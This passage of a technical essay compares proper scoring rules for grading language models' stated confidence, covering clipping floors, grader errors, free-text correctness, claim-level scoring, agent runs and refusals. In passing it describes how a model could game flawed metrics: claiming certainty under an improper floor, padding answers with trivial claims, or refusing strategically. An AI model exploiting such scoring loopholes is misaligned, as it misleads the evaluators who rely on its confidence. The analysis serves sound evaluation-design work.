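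The second model would still do better under those two rules if it had assigned slightly less probability to the right option. With 0.45 on the right option and the rest divided evenly, its Brier penalty would be 0.40, still well below 0.50.

In *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) studied tests in which students assign probabilities to the options. They proved that with three or more options, the logarithmic score and its rescaled versions are the only smooth proper rules that are local, meaning that the penalty is a function *f* of only the probability given to the right option. If an honest report minimizes the expected penalty, then moving a tiny amount of probability from one option to another in that report must leave the expected penalty unchanged. This requires *p*₁*f*′(*p*₁) = *p*₂*f*′(*p*₂), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the believed probabilities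 of the two options. Because a third option can take the remaining probability, *p*₁ and *p*₂ can vary freely, so *x* times *f*′(*x*) must be the same constant for every *x*. Only a multiple of the logarithm has this property.

With two outcomes, *p*₂ is always 1 − *p*₁, so locality is a much weaker condition and many rules satisfy it. Locality therefore gives no reason to prefer one of the three rules for scoring a single confidence in a single answer.

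*In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* (McCutcheon, 2019) shows that the result holds without assuming that the function is smooth, and argues that a good score should be local. In its main example, someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7. Amy gives the die a one-in-three chance of landing on six, and Beatrice gives it one in two. The coin lands heads. Amy's Brier penalty is 0.140 and Beatrice's is 0.135, although their forecasts for the coin were the same and nobody rolled the die.

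Locality also makes the logarithmic score consistent when several questions are combined. McCutcheon describes two people forecasting rain in New York and Tokyo, who both treat the weather in the two cities as independent. One gives each city a probability of 1/2, and the other gives New York 1/3 and Tokyo 4/5. It rains in both. Adding the Brier penalties for the two cities gives 0.500 for the first forecaster and 0.484 for the second, so the second did better. Scoring the same forecasts over the four possible combinations of weather gives 0.750 and 0.844, so the first did better. The logarithmic penalties are 1.386 and 1.322 with either method, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

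The difference between the rules matters in practice when there are many possible outcomes. A knockout tournament with 64 competitors has 63 matches and 2⁶³ possible results. To score a forecast of the whole tournament, the logarithmic rule requires only the probability given to each match's winner, conditional on the earlier results, whereas the Brier rule requires a probability for every possible result of the tournament. Language models generate replies in a similar sequence, with each token's probability depending on the tokens before it.

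Unlike the other two scores, the logarithmic score can reward a model for giving probabilities that add up to more than 1. A post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, *Updating by minimizing expected inaccuracy* (2020), points out that if such reports are allowed, giving every option a probability of 1 gets the best possible score. Suppose a model assigns 0.9 to one of two options and 0.4 to the other. Lowering these to 0.75 and 0.25 would reduce its two-option Brier penalty by 0.045 whichever option was right, but would increase its logarithmic penalty either way. The spherical score wouldn't change if 0.9 and 0.4 were rescaled to add up to 1, because it divides by the length of the probability vector. Anyone applying the logarithmic score to probabilities that a model wrote out should therefore first check that they add up to 1.

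### One wrong answer at 100%

A model that reports 100% confidence in an answer assigns zero probability to being wrong. If the answer is wrong, the logarithmic penalty is infinite, and so is the average penalty for the whole test. A model that makes one such error in ten thousand answers therefore gets the same average as a model that makes one on every answer. Shuford, Albert and Massengill concluded that the rule was "impossible to realize in practice", and asked, as McCutcheon quotes them, "how can one give a student a score of minus infinity?"

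The problem can easily arise with stated confidence, because a model can write 100% as easily as any other number. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) asked a version of Llama 3 to rate its confidence from 0 to 10, where 10 meant certain that the answer was correct. Before any training on confidence, the model mostly gave 8 or more.

The usual remedy is clipping, which moves any confidence too close to 0 or 1 to a small fixed distance from that endpoint. With a floor of 0.001, the scorer treats 100% as 99.9% and 0% as 0.1%. Every penalty is then finite, but the largest possible penalty depends on the floor. Suppose two models each answer 98 out of 100 questions correctly, one with 100% confidence in every answer and the other with 80%.

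| Floor | Cost of one wrong answer at 100% | Average, always 100% | Average, always 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.102 | 0.251 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.139 | 0.251 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 0.184 | 0.251 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 0.276 | 0.251 |
| none | infinite | infinite | 0.251 |

The model that is always certain wins by a clear margin with a floor of 0.001 but loses with a floor of one in a million, even though its answers and confidence are the same. A published logarithmic average therefore means little unless the floor is reported too. To convert the average to a different floor, readers also need to know how many answers hit the limit and how many of those were wrong.

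### What a floor does to the guarantee

Clipping both ends weakens the guarantee slightly, leaving the rule proper but not strictly proper. An honest report still minimizes the expected penalty, but other reports can tie with it. A model that is 99.95% sure gets the same penalty for reporting 99.9%, 99.95% or 100%, because the scorer treats them all as 99.9%. Clipping removes all the weight on thresholds above 0.999 and below 0.001. Bani-Harouni and colleagues, who clipped their training reward at 0.001, acknowledge the ties and consider them negligible when the floor is small enough.

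An almost identical method, in which the scorer leaves the report unchanged and applies the floor only to the probability it gave to what happened, has a worse effect. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of training models to forecast news events, proves that this makes the rule improper. Under its floor of 0.001, a report of 100% has no penalty if right and a penalty of 6.9 if wrong, the same as a wrong report of 99.9%. A model that is 99.95% sure therefore gets the same 6.9 penalty for being wrong whether it reports 99.95% or 100%. Reporting 100% also avoids the small penalty for being right at 99.95%, so it is strictly the better report.

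The incentive to report certainty also applies to some beliefs that the floor does not clip. A model that is 99.8% sure has an expected penalty of 0.0144 if it reports 99.8% and 0.0138 if it reports 100%. Reporting 100% gives the lower expected penalty for any belief above about 99.73%. The gain is tiny, but it rewards the claims of certainty that the logarithmic score is supposed to discourage. Ye and colleagues used the Brier score, which needs no floor, for their main training runs.

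Studies of language models set the limit in several ways. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models play 50 rounds of a four-option quiz, then showed them their past scores before asking new questions. They limited confidence to between 25% and 99%. The lower limit never forces a model to overstate its confidence if it picks the option it rates most likely, since the most likely of four options always has at least a 25% chance. The table compares the logarithmic penalties before each study's rescaling.

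| Study | Right answer at the top confidence | Wrong answer at the top confidence | Best report for a model that is 99.95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 0.010 | 4.6 | 99%, the maximum |
| Turtel and colleagues | 0.001 | 6.9 | anything from 99.9% up |
| Ye and colleagues (logarithmic option) | 0 | 6.9 | 100% |

A limit on the confidence a model may report is the cleanest of these options, provided that the prompt states it. If the limit is 99%, a report of 99% then means "99% or more" to both the model and anyone reading its answers. However, the score can't distinguish 99% confidence from 99.99%.

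Bani-Harouni and colleagues clipped at the same floor as Turtel and colleagues, but their scale had only eleven steps, and here the floor does more than prevent an error message. A model that can choose only between 9, scored as 0.9, and 10, scored as 0.999, should choose 10 when it is more than 97.8% sure. If the floor were one in a million, it should wait until it was 99.1% sure. On a coarse scale, the floor partly decides what "10" means. (The formula printed in *Rewarding Doubt* for wrong answers limits the wrong end and would still produce the logarithm of zero, so anyone reusing the method should follow the description in the text.)

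A finite worst score also lets developers penalize a missing answer more heavily than any valid forecast. Turtel and colleagues gave any reply without a readable probability a logarithmic reward of −8, a little worse than the −6.9 for the worst valid forecast. Without clipping, a model that claimed certainty and was wrong would score −∞, which is worse than any finite penalty for an unreadable reply.

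### The case for a harsh penalty

A bounded score such as the Brier score adds little penalty for the overconfidence that can lead to ruinous errors. Suppose a program lets a model delete files without asking when its confidence is at least 99.9%. The model is right 99% of the time but always reports 99.9%, so it makes ten times as many mistakes as its users expect. Reporting 99.9% instead of an honest 99% raises its average Brier score by less than 1%, from 0.0099 to 0.00998, but raises its average logarithmic score by 25%, from 0.056 to 0.070.

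McCutcheon defends the logarithmic rule on the grounds that it measures information. In a guessing game with 1,024 possible numbers, a question that rules out half the remaining numbers supplies one *bit*, and ten such questions identify the number. Similarly, a forecaster who gave rain a probability of 1/4 gains two bits on seeing it rain, because that probability has to double twice to reach 1. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty is the number of bits the forecaster still had to learn. The penalty is only about 40 bits when an event given a one-in-a-trillion chance happens, and it is infinite only when the forecaster had called the event impossible. McCutcheon considers that fair, since someone who really believed the event was impossible would accept any bet against it and go on losing.

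The logarithmic score also measures how strongly the evidence favours one forecaster over another. Multiplying the probabilities each model gave to the ten outcomes gives 0.009 for A and 0.019 for B, so B made the actual record about twice as likely. If you had trusted the two sets of confidences equally at the start, you would now have reason to trust B's about twice as much. Adding up logarithmic penalties is equivalent to this calculation, but adding up Brier or spherical scores is not.

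Fang and colleagues chose the logarithmic rule for a more practical reason. In their game, an answer given with 99% confidence earned 60 points if it was right and lost 187 if it was wrong. In pilot runs, losses of that size gave overconfident models a clearer signal than an alternative in which the gain and the loss were equal. That alternative favours the most extreme report allowed, as absolute error does, so it can't be strictly proper, although they describe it that way. Their pilot therefore compared a proper rule with an improper one, and we can't tell from it how the logarithmic rule would have done against the Brier score.

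### The case for a bounded one

The harsh logarithmic penalty is justified only if outcomes are recorded correctly. Suppose two models answer 100 questions correctly, one with 99.9% confidence in every answer and the other with 97%. The first deserves the better score. But if the answer key is wrong on one question, both models are marked wrong on it. The first model's average logarithmic penalty then rises from 0.001 to 0.070 and the second's from 0.030 to 0.065, which reverses their ranking. Under the Brier score, the first model stays narrowly ahead, at 0.0100 against 0.0103.

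If graders get 1% of outcomes wrong, a model that is justifiably 99.99% sure of an answer can still receive a large logarithmic penalty for reporting that confidence. To do well on the logarithmic score, it would have to report the probability that the grader will mark the answer correct, rather than the probability that the answer is correct.

The economist Reinhard Selten objected to the logarithmic score on related grounds in 1998. McCutcheon quotes his complaint that it is too sensitive to differences between very small probabilities, when there is usually no good reason to prefer one in a hundred thousand to one in ten billion. McCutcheon replies that the difference hardly affects the average score if the event really is that rare. This reply works for a coin that might land on its edge, but less well for a benchmark, where grading mistakes can make an outcome given a probability of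 one in ten billion occur once in every few hundred questions.

Selten also thought a rule should be neutral between two theories when one of them is true and nobody knows which. The expected extra penalty for forecasting 1/2 when the truth is 1/4 should equal the penalty for forecasting 1/4 when the truth is 1/2. The Brier score meets this condition, but under the logarithmic score the two penalties are 0.131 and 0.144. McCutcheon answers that the Brier score loses its neutrality when each forecaster adds a perfectly accurate forecast of a second, independent event and the scorer grades the two events together. Neither argument helps much in choosing a rule for right-or-wrong grading, where the reliability of the outcomes matters more.

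### Which rule for which use

The Brier score is the best default for scoring a model's stated confidence in its own answer. It can score confidences of 0% and 100% without adjusting them, and it limits the effect of an incorrectly graded answer. It also weights all decision thresholds equally, which is suitable when users' thresholds are unknown.

The logarithmic score is the better choice when people will act only at very high confidence and the grading is reliable enough to test such claims. Exam-style code checked by thorough tests might qualify, but essays marked by another model probably wouldn't. The logarithmic score is also the natural rule for probabilities read directly from a model, which are rarely exactly zero, and for long sequences of outcomes, where there are too many possible sequences to list. The evaluator should fix the floor before seeing results and publish it with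 the number of answers that reached it.

The spherical score makes sense mainly when the decisions that matter have thresholds near one half. It usually ranks models as the Brier score does, but it is harder to explain. Of the three rules, it also adds the smallest penalty when confidence in a wrong answer rises from high to certain.

Computing a second score from the same confidences and outcomes takes almost no extra work. If the Brier and logarithmic scores rank two models differently, it is best to read the most confident wrong answers first, because a few of them, or a few grading errors, often account for the whole difference in ranking.

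## Deciding what counts as correct when answers are free text

Under a proper scoring rule, a model gets its best expected score by reporting its probability that the grader will mark the answer correct. Suppose a quiz program asks who wrote *Frankenstein* and accepts only the exact text "Mary Shelley". A model that answers "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" is right, but the program records a 0. If the model is certain of the author but assigns a 60% probability to its wording matching the stored text, its best report is 0.6, even if the prompt asked for the probability that the answer is true. An evaluator therefore has to decide what counts as correct before collecting or scoring any confidences.

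### From listed options to one yes-or-no outcome

In a multiple-choice test, the evaluator decides what counts as correct by writing the options. A program can grade the answer by comparing letters, and the model can give a probability for every option. However, choosing an option is easier than producing an answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would score 10%, and 83% on a two-option version of TruthfulQA. A model may therefore be confident in a multiple-choice answer only because the other options look wrong.

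Most questions people ask a language model come without answer options. A right answer can be worded in many ways, and the number of wrong answers is unlimited, so nobody can list every possible answer and ask for a probability for each. Damani, Puri and colleagues note in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) that a full distribution over answers would sometimes be more useful than a single confidence, but they consider it generally impractical to list and score every answer, especially for models that reason at length before answering.

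The usual solution, as in the Canberra example, is to score the confidence in one answer against one yes-or-no outcome. All other answers are then grouped together as "not this one". The scoring rule is still strictly proper for that confidence, but the score does not depend on how the model divided the rest of its probability among the other answers.

*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026), a forecasting benchmark, uses this method even for multiple-choice questions, because its agents submit only a chosen option and a confidence. The paper calls the result a "reduced multiclass scoring rule". Suppose two agents both choose option A with confidence 0.5, and B turns out to be right. The first gave B a probability of 0.45 and the second gave it 0.05, with the rest spread evenly over C and D. Both get a reduced Brier penalty of 0.25, but the original Brier penalties, which use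 all four probabilities, would be 0.55 and 1.25. The reduced logarithmic penalty is 0.69 for both, because the formula counts the whole 0.5 that each agent didn't put on A as probability on B. The full logarithmic penalties would be 0.80 and 3.00.

A model can recover some of this information by giving several answers, each with its own confidence. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained a model to do this and averaged the Brier penalties over the answers. If only one answer can be right, the confidences must add up to no more than 1, and the remainder is the probability that none of them is right. If several can be right at once, as with a list of plausible diagnoses, the confidences may add up to more than 1. In one example, the model gave tuberculosis 0.4, pneumonia 0.3 and bronchitis 0.3. If tuberculosis were the only accepted diagnosis, the average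 penalty would be 0.18.

On the medical questions, the trained model's lists of three contained 0.77 accepted diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three samples from a model trained to give one answer. But the first diagnosis on the list was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

### Exact match, equivalence and model graders

The simplest grader for free text is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference answer after minor clean-up. Looser programs accept any answer that contains the reference. Meaning-equivalence models, trained on pairs of answers, estimate whether two answers mean the same thing. The most flexible option is to give another language model the question, the reference and the answer, and ask whether the answer is correct.

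*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared such graders on 384 trivia answers that people had checked for factual accuracy. Because some graders give partial scores, the table shows the average credit each gave to wrong answers and withheld from right ones.

| Grader | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from right answers |
|---|---|---|
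| Exact match | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Answer contains the reference | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| BEM, an equivalence model | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Language model with the reference, yes or no | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| FactForm, a language model with the reference and retrieved facts | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Exact match almost never accepts a wrong answer, but here it rejected most of the right ones. Damani and colleagues used it to grade answers when they trained a model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Their reward therefore encourages the model to report its probability of matching the stored answer exactly, which may be well below its probability of being right.

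Grading free-text answers with a model is much easier when the model has a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues measured how well model graders agreed with a reliable rule-based checker on hard mathematics problems, using a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. DeepSeek V3 scored 0.72 when judging answers unaided and 0.98 when comparing them with a reference. A model several hundred times smaller scored 0.97 with the reference. The advantage disappears when a solution is easier to check than to compare. For example, if the task is to draw any network that contains a loop, looking for a loop is simpler than deciding whether the drawing is equivalent to a reference drawing.

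Reference answers can also be incomplete. Feng and colleagues found 26 answers that a dataset labeled wrong based on its references but that human fact-checkers judged right. Model graders given only the references scored these answers about 0.3 on average, while graders given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78. Their own grader, FactForm, accepts an answer that matches the reference and checks any other answer against facts retrieved using only the question, so the answer can't influence which facts are retrieved.

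High agreement between people and model graders is limited evidence that their grades are correct when both rely on the same reference answers. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with two human graders on 400 short answers about as well as the humans agreed with each other. But the humans were also comparing answers with the stored references, so an error in a reference would have misled all three graders.

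The grading instructions, as well as the choice of grader, affect which answers count as correct. Chi and colleagues accept a numerical forecast within 10% of the true value, so a confidence of 0.8 in such a forecast would mean an 80% chance of being within that range. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) has questions with several right answers, and its grader marks a reply wrong if any item in it is wrong. If the grader doesn't also require a complete list, a model can be marked correct for naming just one item to which it assigns high confidence.

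Evaluators also need a rule for refusals and for answers that the grader can't judge. In tests by Feng and colleagues, 79% to 89% of the answers that model graders labelled "cannot judge" were correct, so dropping them would make a model look less accurate than it is.

### How grading errors change the best report

Suppose the grader accepts wrong answers at rate *a* and rejects right ones at rate *b*. A model that believes its answer has probability *p* of being right can get a recorded 1 in two ways: the answer is right and the grader accepts it, or the answer is wrong and the grader accepts it anyway. The probability of a recorded 1, and therefore the best report under any strictly proper rule, is

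*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

If a model's answer has probability *p* = 0.9 of being correct, and the grader accepts a wrong answer with probability *a* = 0.10 and rejects a correct one with probability *b* = 0.05, the model should report *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a* = 0.855 + 0.010 = 0.865. A model that is certain its answer is correct should report 0.95, and one that is certain it is wrong should report 0.10. Grading errors move the best report towards *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is 0.67 here, so the model should lower confidences above that point and raise those below it.

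For a model that reports its true belief of 0.9, the expected Brier penalty rises from 0.090 with a perfect grader to 0.118 with this one. Reporting 0.9 instead of 0.865 accounts for only 0.001 of the increase, and the rest comes from the extra randomness in the outcomes.

Measured error rates depend heavily on the task. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) used GPT-5 to grade exam questions with whole-number answers, and its verdicts matched those of fixed rules in 99.3% of about 70,000 cases. Grading was less reliable for the legal questions in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), where a model grader and human raters disagreed on 11.7 of every 100 answers. The grader rejected 10.8 that the humans accepted, often because the answers were accurate but not specific enough, and accepted 0.9 that the humans rejected. Since the humans accepted 72 of every 100, *b* is 0.15 and *a* is about 0.03. A model that is certain of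 a legal answer should therefore report only 0.85 when this grader marks it.

Disagreement can be much larger when grading depends on judgment. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes chat-based exams that one language model graded during the chat and another, Claude Fable 5, graded later from the transcripts. The two gave the same grade in only 35% of 40 attempts. The original grader gave the top grade to 20 attempts and Claude to 2, so someone forecasting top grades should have averaged 50% confidence for the original grader and 5% for Claude.

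Grading errors can also change which set of confidences gets the better score. Feng and colleagues compared models' stated confidences with versions recalibrated to fit exact-match grades. On 141 new answers, the recalibrated confidences had a Brier score 0.239 better than the originals under exact match, but 0.103 worse under human grading. If a user had relied only on answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, recalibration would have made them discard 57 right answers per 100 and only 8 wrong ones. On a second set of questions, the difference under human grading was only 0.017 and could have been due to chance.

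For example, one correct answer failed the exact-match test, and the adjustment had lowered its confidence from 1.00 to 0.72. Under human grading, the penalties are 0 for the original confidence and 0.08 for the adjusted one, so the original is better. Under exact match they are 1 and 0.52, so the adjusted confidence has the lower penalty. In general, a grading error shifts the comparison by twice the gap between the two confidences, here 2 × 0.28 = 0.56, and has no effect when the confidences are equal. Errors in one direction add up if they always favour the same set of confidences, so a grader's average error rate isn't enough to predict whether it will reverse a ranking.

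### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

If the error rates are known, an evaluator can undo their effect on average. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, replace each penalty with a combination of two. Let *R* be the ordinary penalty if the answer is right and *W* the penalty if it is wrong. The corrected penalties are

((1 − *a*)*R* − *bW*) / (1 − *a* − *b*) if the grader accepts the answer, and ((1 − *b*)*W* − *aR*) / (1 − *a* − *b*) if the grader rejects it

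For a confidence of 0.9 under the Brier score, *R* is 0.01 and *W* is 0.81. With *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.05, the corrected penalties are −0.037 and 0.904. A right answer gets the first penalty 95% of the time and the second 5% of the time, which averages to 0.01, the same as under a perfect grader. The best confidence to report is again the probability that the answer is right.

The correction makes individual scores noisier, because dividing by 1 − *a* − *b* widens the gap between the two penalties. With the error rates above, the gap grows by 18%, but if both rates were 0.4, it would be five times as wide. If the rates add up to 1, the grader's verdicts carry no information and the formula divides by zero.

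To estimate the rates, people have to grade a sample of the same answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses such a sample to correct measured accuracy by subtracting *a* and dividing by 1 − *a* − *b*. The legal grader accepted 62.1% of answers, and the correction raises this to 72%, the figure from human grading. The hand-graded sample can contain a different share of right answers from the test, as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both. Human grading may still be a better use of the budget. Lee and colleagues tested seven model graders on Chatbot Arena, where the task is to predict which of two replies people preferred, and none was accurate enough for a corrected estimate to beat one based on the human labels alone.

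A grader can also be too inaccurate for its errors to be corrected. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model grader checking conversations with transaction agents caught only about a fifth of the failures, and on one set it flagged none. If a grader accepts everything, no formula can recover the true failure rate from its verdicts.

Liu and Chen's correction also assumes that the error rates are the same for every answer, whatever its confidence, which often won't be true. If a model is less confident about unusual names, and the grader more often rejects them when they are right, low-confidence answers have a higher *b*. Feng and colleagues tested how much it matters which answers are misgraded, using a grader that had led to the wrong choice of confidences in one group of answers. When they shuffled its errors among comparable answers, the wrong choice persisted in only 8% of shuffles.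 Anyone grading a sample by hand should therefore estimate the error rates separately for high and low confidences.

### Partial credit

Some graders give a mark between 0 and 1, such as the share of tests that a program passes. The Brier score can use this mark as the outcome. If *y* is the mark and *m* its expected value, the expected penalty for a report of *q* is

(*q* − *m*)² + the variance of *y*

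The reported confidence doesn't affect the variance, so the best confidence to report is *m*, the expected mark. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines its score for graded answers this way.

An answer's expected mark can differ from its probability of being fully correct. Suppose one program is certain to pass exactly half of its tests, while another is equally likely to pass all of them or none. The best report is 0.5 for both, but the first has no chance of being fully correct and the second has a 50% chance. Their Brier penalties also differ, at 0 and 0.25, because only the first program's mark is predictable.

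The prompt should therefore ask for the quantity that the grader records. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) does this by asking models what fraction of the tests they expect to pass, or what fraction of the instructions they expect to have followed. If users need a working program, it is better to record a 1 only when every test passes and to ask for the probability that they all will.

The same algebra applies when the outcome is a model's success rate over several attempts at one question. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this target. The confidence then describes how often the model gets the question right, but a user with one particular answer may need the probability that this answer is correct. Measuring the rate from a limited number of attempts adds to the penalty. If the true rate is 0.7, ten attempts add 0.7 × 0.3 / 10 = 0.021 on average, even for a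 perfect forecast. The average addition is the same for every set of confidences scored against the same attempts, so it doesn't change their ranking.

### Long answers

A long answer can contain dozens of statements, some right and some wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a single right-or-wrong label discards much of this detail, and they consider defining correctness for open-ended text an unsolved problem. A single label also makes confidence less useful. If a biography contains 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is 36%, and a calibrated confidence of 0.36 doesn't help the reader find the likely mistake.

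The alternative is to split the answer into claims, get a confidence for each, grade them separately and average the penalties. Sentences are easier to separate than claims, but "She was born in Leeds in 1952" contains two facts and is wrong if either is wrong. Splitting the sentence into two claims gives the reader more information but doubles its weight in the average.

The choice of claims affects the score even if the model reports every confidence honestly. Suppose a model makes ten substantive claims, each with a 70% chance of being true, and reports 0.7 for all of them. Its expected Brier score is 0.21. If it adds ten trivial claims, such as "Leeds is a city", with a confidence of 1, the average falls to 0.105, although the substantive claims are no more accurate than before. Adding up the penalties instead of averaging them removes the reward for padding, but the model can still improve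 its total by leaving out anything uncertain, and an empty answer would get a perfect score.

One remedy is to fix the claims in advance, as an examiner does with a marking scheme. Every model then has to give a probability for the same statements, such as "the subject was born before 1950", and can't gain by leaving out the hard ones. This works only if the evaluator knows beforehand what a good answer should cover. Grading errors also remain possible. *BLUEX v2* (2026) had a language model grade open exam answers against fixed criteria. The grader agreed with one human reviewer on 89.5% of 200 judgments and with another on 87%, while the reviewers agreed with each other on 94.5%. Most of the grader's errors were accepting answers that the humans had rejected.

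If the claims have to come from the answer itself, the evaluator can compare the model with a reference forecaster that sees each claim but not the model's confidence. The score for a claim is the reference's Brier penalty minus the model's, so higher is better. If the model honestly reports its probability *p* and the reference reports *r*, the model's expected gain under *p* is (*p* − *r*)². If the reference gives "Leeds is a city" a probability of 0.99, a model that is certain of it gains only 0.0001. If the model gives a claim 70% and the reference gives it 50%, the expected gain is 0.04. Adding up these gains removes the penalty for honest uncertainty and most of the reward for padding. But a model could still raise its score by rewording a claim or adding obscure facts that nobody asked for, so the evaluator would have to remove duplicates and irrelevant claims first.

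### Agents and unfinished runs

An agent takes many steps before anyone knows whether it succeeded, and a user may want to intervene before the end. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) therefore ask for the probability of eventual success at every step. Once the run ends, they score each report against the final outcome and take a weighted sum of the scores, with weights fixed in advance. Suppose an agent reports 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8 over three steps and then succeeds. Its Brier penalties are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.04, which average 0.23 with equal weights. Raghu and colleagues normally give earlier steps more weight, in this case 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, which makes the total 0.25.

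The combined score is strictly proper because each step's score is. If the evaluator instead averages the reports and then scores the average, an agent may score better by misreporting. Suppose an agent honestly reports 0.5 at the first of two steps and then learns that its chance of success is 0.9. An honest second report would bring the average to only 0.7. Reporting 1 would bring it to 0.75, which is closer to 0.9 and so lowers the expected penalty.

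Many runs stop at a step limit before reaching any outcome. In a test on WebShop, a simulated online store, Raghu and colleagues excluded 192 runs that had stopped because of malformed output, which left 163 finished runs and 145 that had reached the limit. Leaving out the unfinished runs would bias the sample towards easy tasks, since the finished runs averaged 10 steps and the unfinished ones 30. The exact solution is to estimate each unfinished run's chance of eventual success, for example by continuing it many times from the point where it stopped, and to weight the penalties for success and failure accordingly. This assumes that the limit had nothing to do with how the run was going, so it wouldn't work if a monitor had stopped the runs that looked likely to fail.

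Counting every unfinished run as a failure takes less work. On WebShop, this lowered the average logarithmic penalty from 0.816 to 0.657 because the agent's recalibrated confidences were mostly low, although its performance was the same in both cases. This label changes the event from "eventually succeeds" to "succeeds within the limit". If users care about the second event, the failure label is correct, and the prompt should state the limit.

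## Scoring a confidence the model states in words

The simplest way to get a confidence from a language model is to ask for one. This works with any model that follows instructions, including commercial models whose token probabilities are not available. Usually the model writes an answer and a number in one reply, though some evaluators ask for the number in a second call. A program then extracts both, and a grader marks the answer.

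### The prompt and the parser

The prompt has to set a scale and define the event that the number describes. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) reused a 2023 prompt by Tian and colleagues, in which the model gives its best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave more guidance for four-option questions. Models had to reply in JSON and report their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, where 100 means certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess.

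Vague labels on the confidence scale can distort the score. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, told models that the lowest number meant "no confidence". A model with no idea which of four options is right still has a 25% chance of being correct, but that label may lead it to report 0, which would add 0.0625 to its expected Brier penalty.

On yes-or-no questions, an evaluator can mistake a model's confidence in its answer for its probability of "yes", an error that Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) warn about in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*. A model that answers "no" with confidence 0.95 gives "yes" a probability of 0.05. If "no" is right, the Brier penalty is 0.0025 whether the evaluator compares 0.95 with 1 (the answer was correct) or 0.05 with 0 ("yes" was false). Comparing 0.95 with 0 gives 0.9025 instead.

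The prompt should also specify the form of the answer, such as a full name or a year. When Kim and Kang supplied models with correct answers and asked only for the probability, the stated probability depended partly on how the answer was written.

Free-form replies need a more flexible parser than JSON does. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, used one language model to extract the answer and the confidence, and a separate call to grade the answer. They instructed the parser not to invent anything and to leave the confidence empty if the reply had none. Even a readable number can be ambiguous. On a scale from 0 to 100, "1" means 1%, but if the model has switched to a scale from 0 to 1, "1" means certainty. If the answer is right, the Brier penalty is 0.98 under the first reading and 0 under the second. The evaluator should decide how to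 interpret such numbers before seeing any scores, and should check the parser's output against a sample of replies.

Models usually sample their replies, so it helps to run the whole test several times. The evaluator should score each reply and then average the penalties. Averaging the confidences first makes no sense if the answers differ, because 0.9 for "Canberra" and 0.6 for "Sydney" are forecasts of different events.

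### Refusals and unreadable replies

Some replies contain no usable answer or confidence number. Kim and Kang dropped these, which removed up to 10% of replies. Dropping them does little harm if the failures are random, but it makes a model look better than it is if the model refuses mostly on hard questions.

For this reason, ffrench-Constant and colleagues kept refusals and unreadable replies in the score, replacing each with a randomly chosen option at 25% confidence, which has an expected Brier penalty of 0.1875. GPT-5 Nano failed to give a usable answer 112 times out of 600, and its average Brier score was 0.133. Excluding those replies would have lowered it to about 0.12, roughly level with GPT-5 High, a much stronger model.

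Under this rule, any model that averages worse than 0.1875 could improve its score by refusing everything. The rule also mixes calibration with other policies, because most refusals came on questions about the wording of well-known books, which models often declined to answer for copyright reasons.

Free-text questions have no equivalent of a random guess among four options, so the evaluator needs another way to score refusals. One reasonable choice is to treat a refusal as a confidence of 0.5, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the outcome. Treating it as a wrong answer with zero confidence would be a mistake, since that earns a perfect Brier score. Whichever rule the evaluator picks, readers need the number of refusals next to the score.

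### What coarse numbers cost

Models rarely use the whole confidence scale. Dai and Wang tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on three sets of questions with a scale from 0 to 100. The three numbers each model gave most often made up between 78% and 92% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 values.

Rounding alone barely worsens the expected Brier score. Reporting *q* instead of a believed *p* adds (*q* − *p*)² to the expected penalty, and rounding to the nearest 0.1 changes a stated probability by at most 0.05, so it adds at most 0.0025. The last column assumes that beliefs are spread evenly over the scale.

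| Scale | Step | Largest addition | Average addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 0.01 | 0.000025 | 0.000008 |
| 0 to 20 | 0.05 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.0008 |
| 0 to 5 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.0033 |

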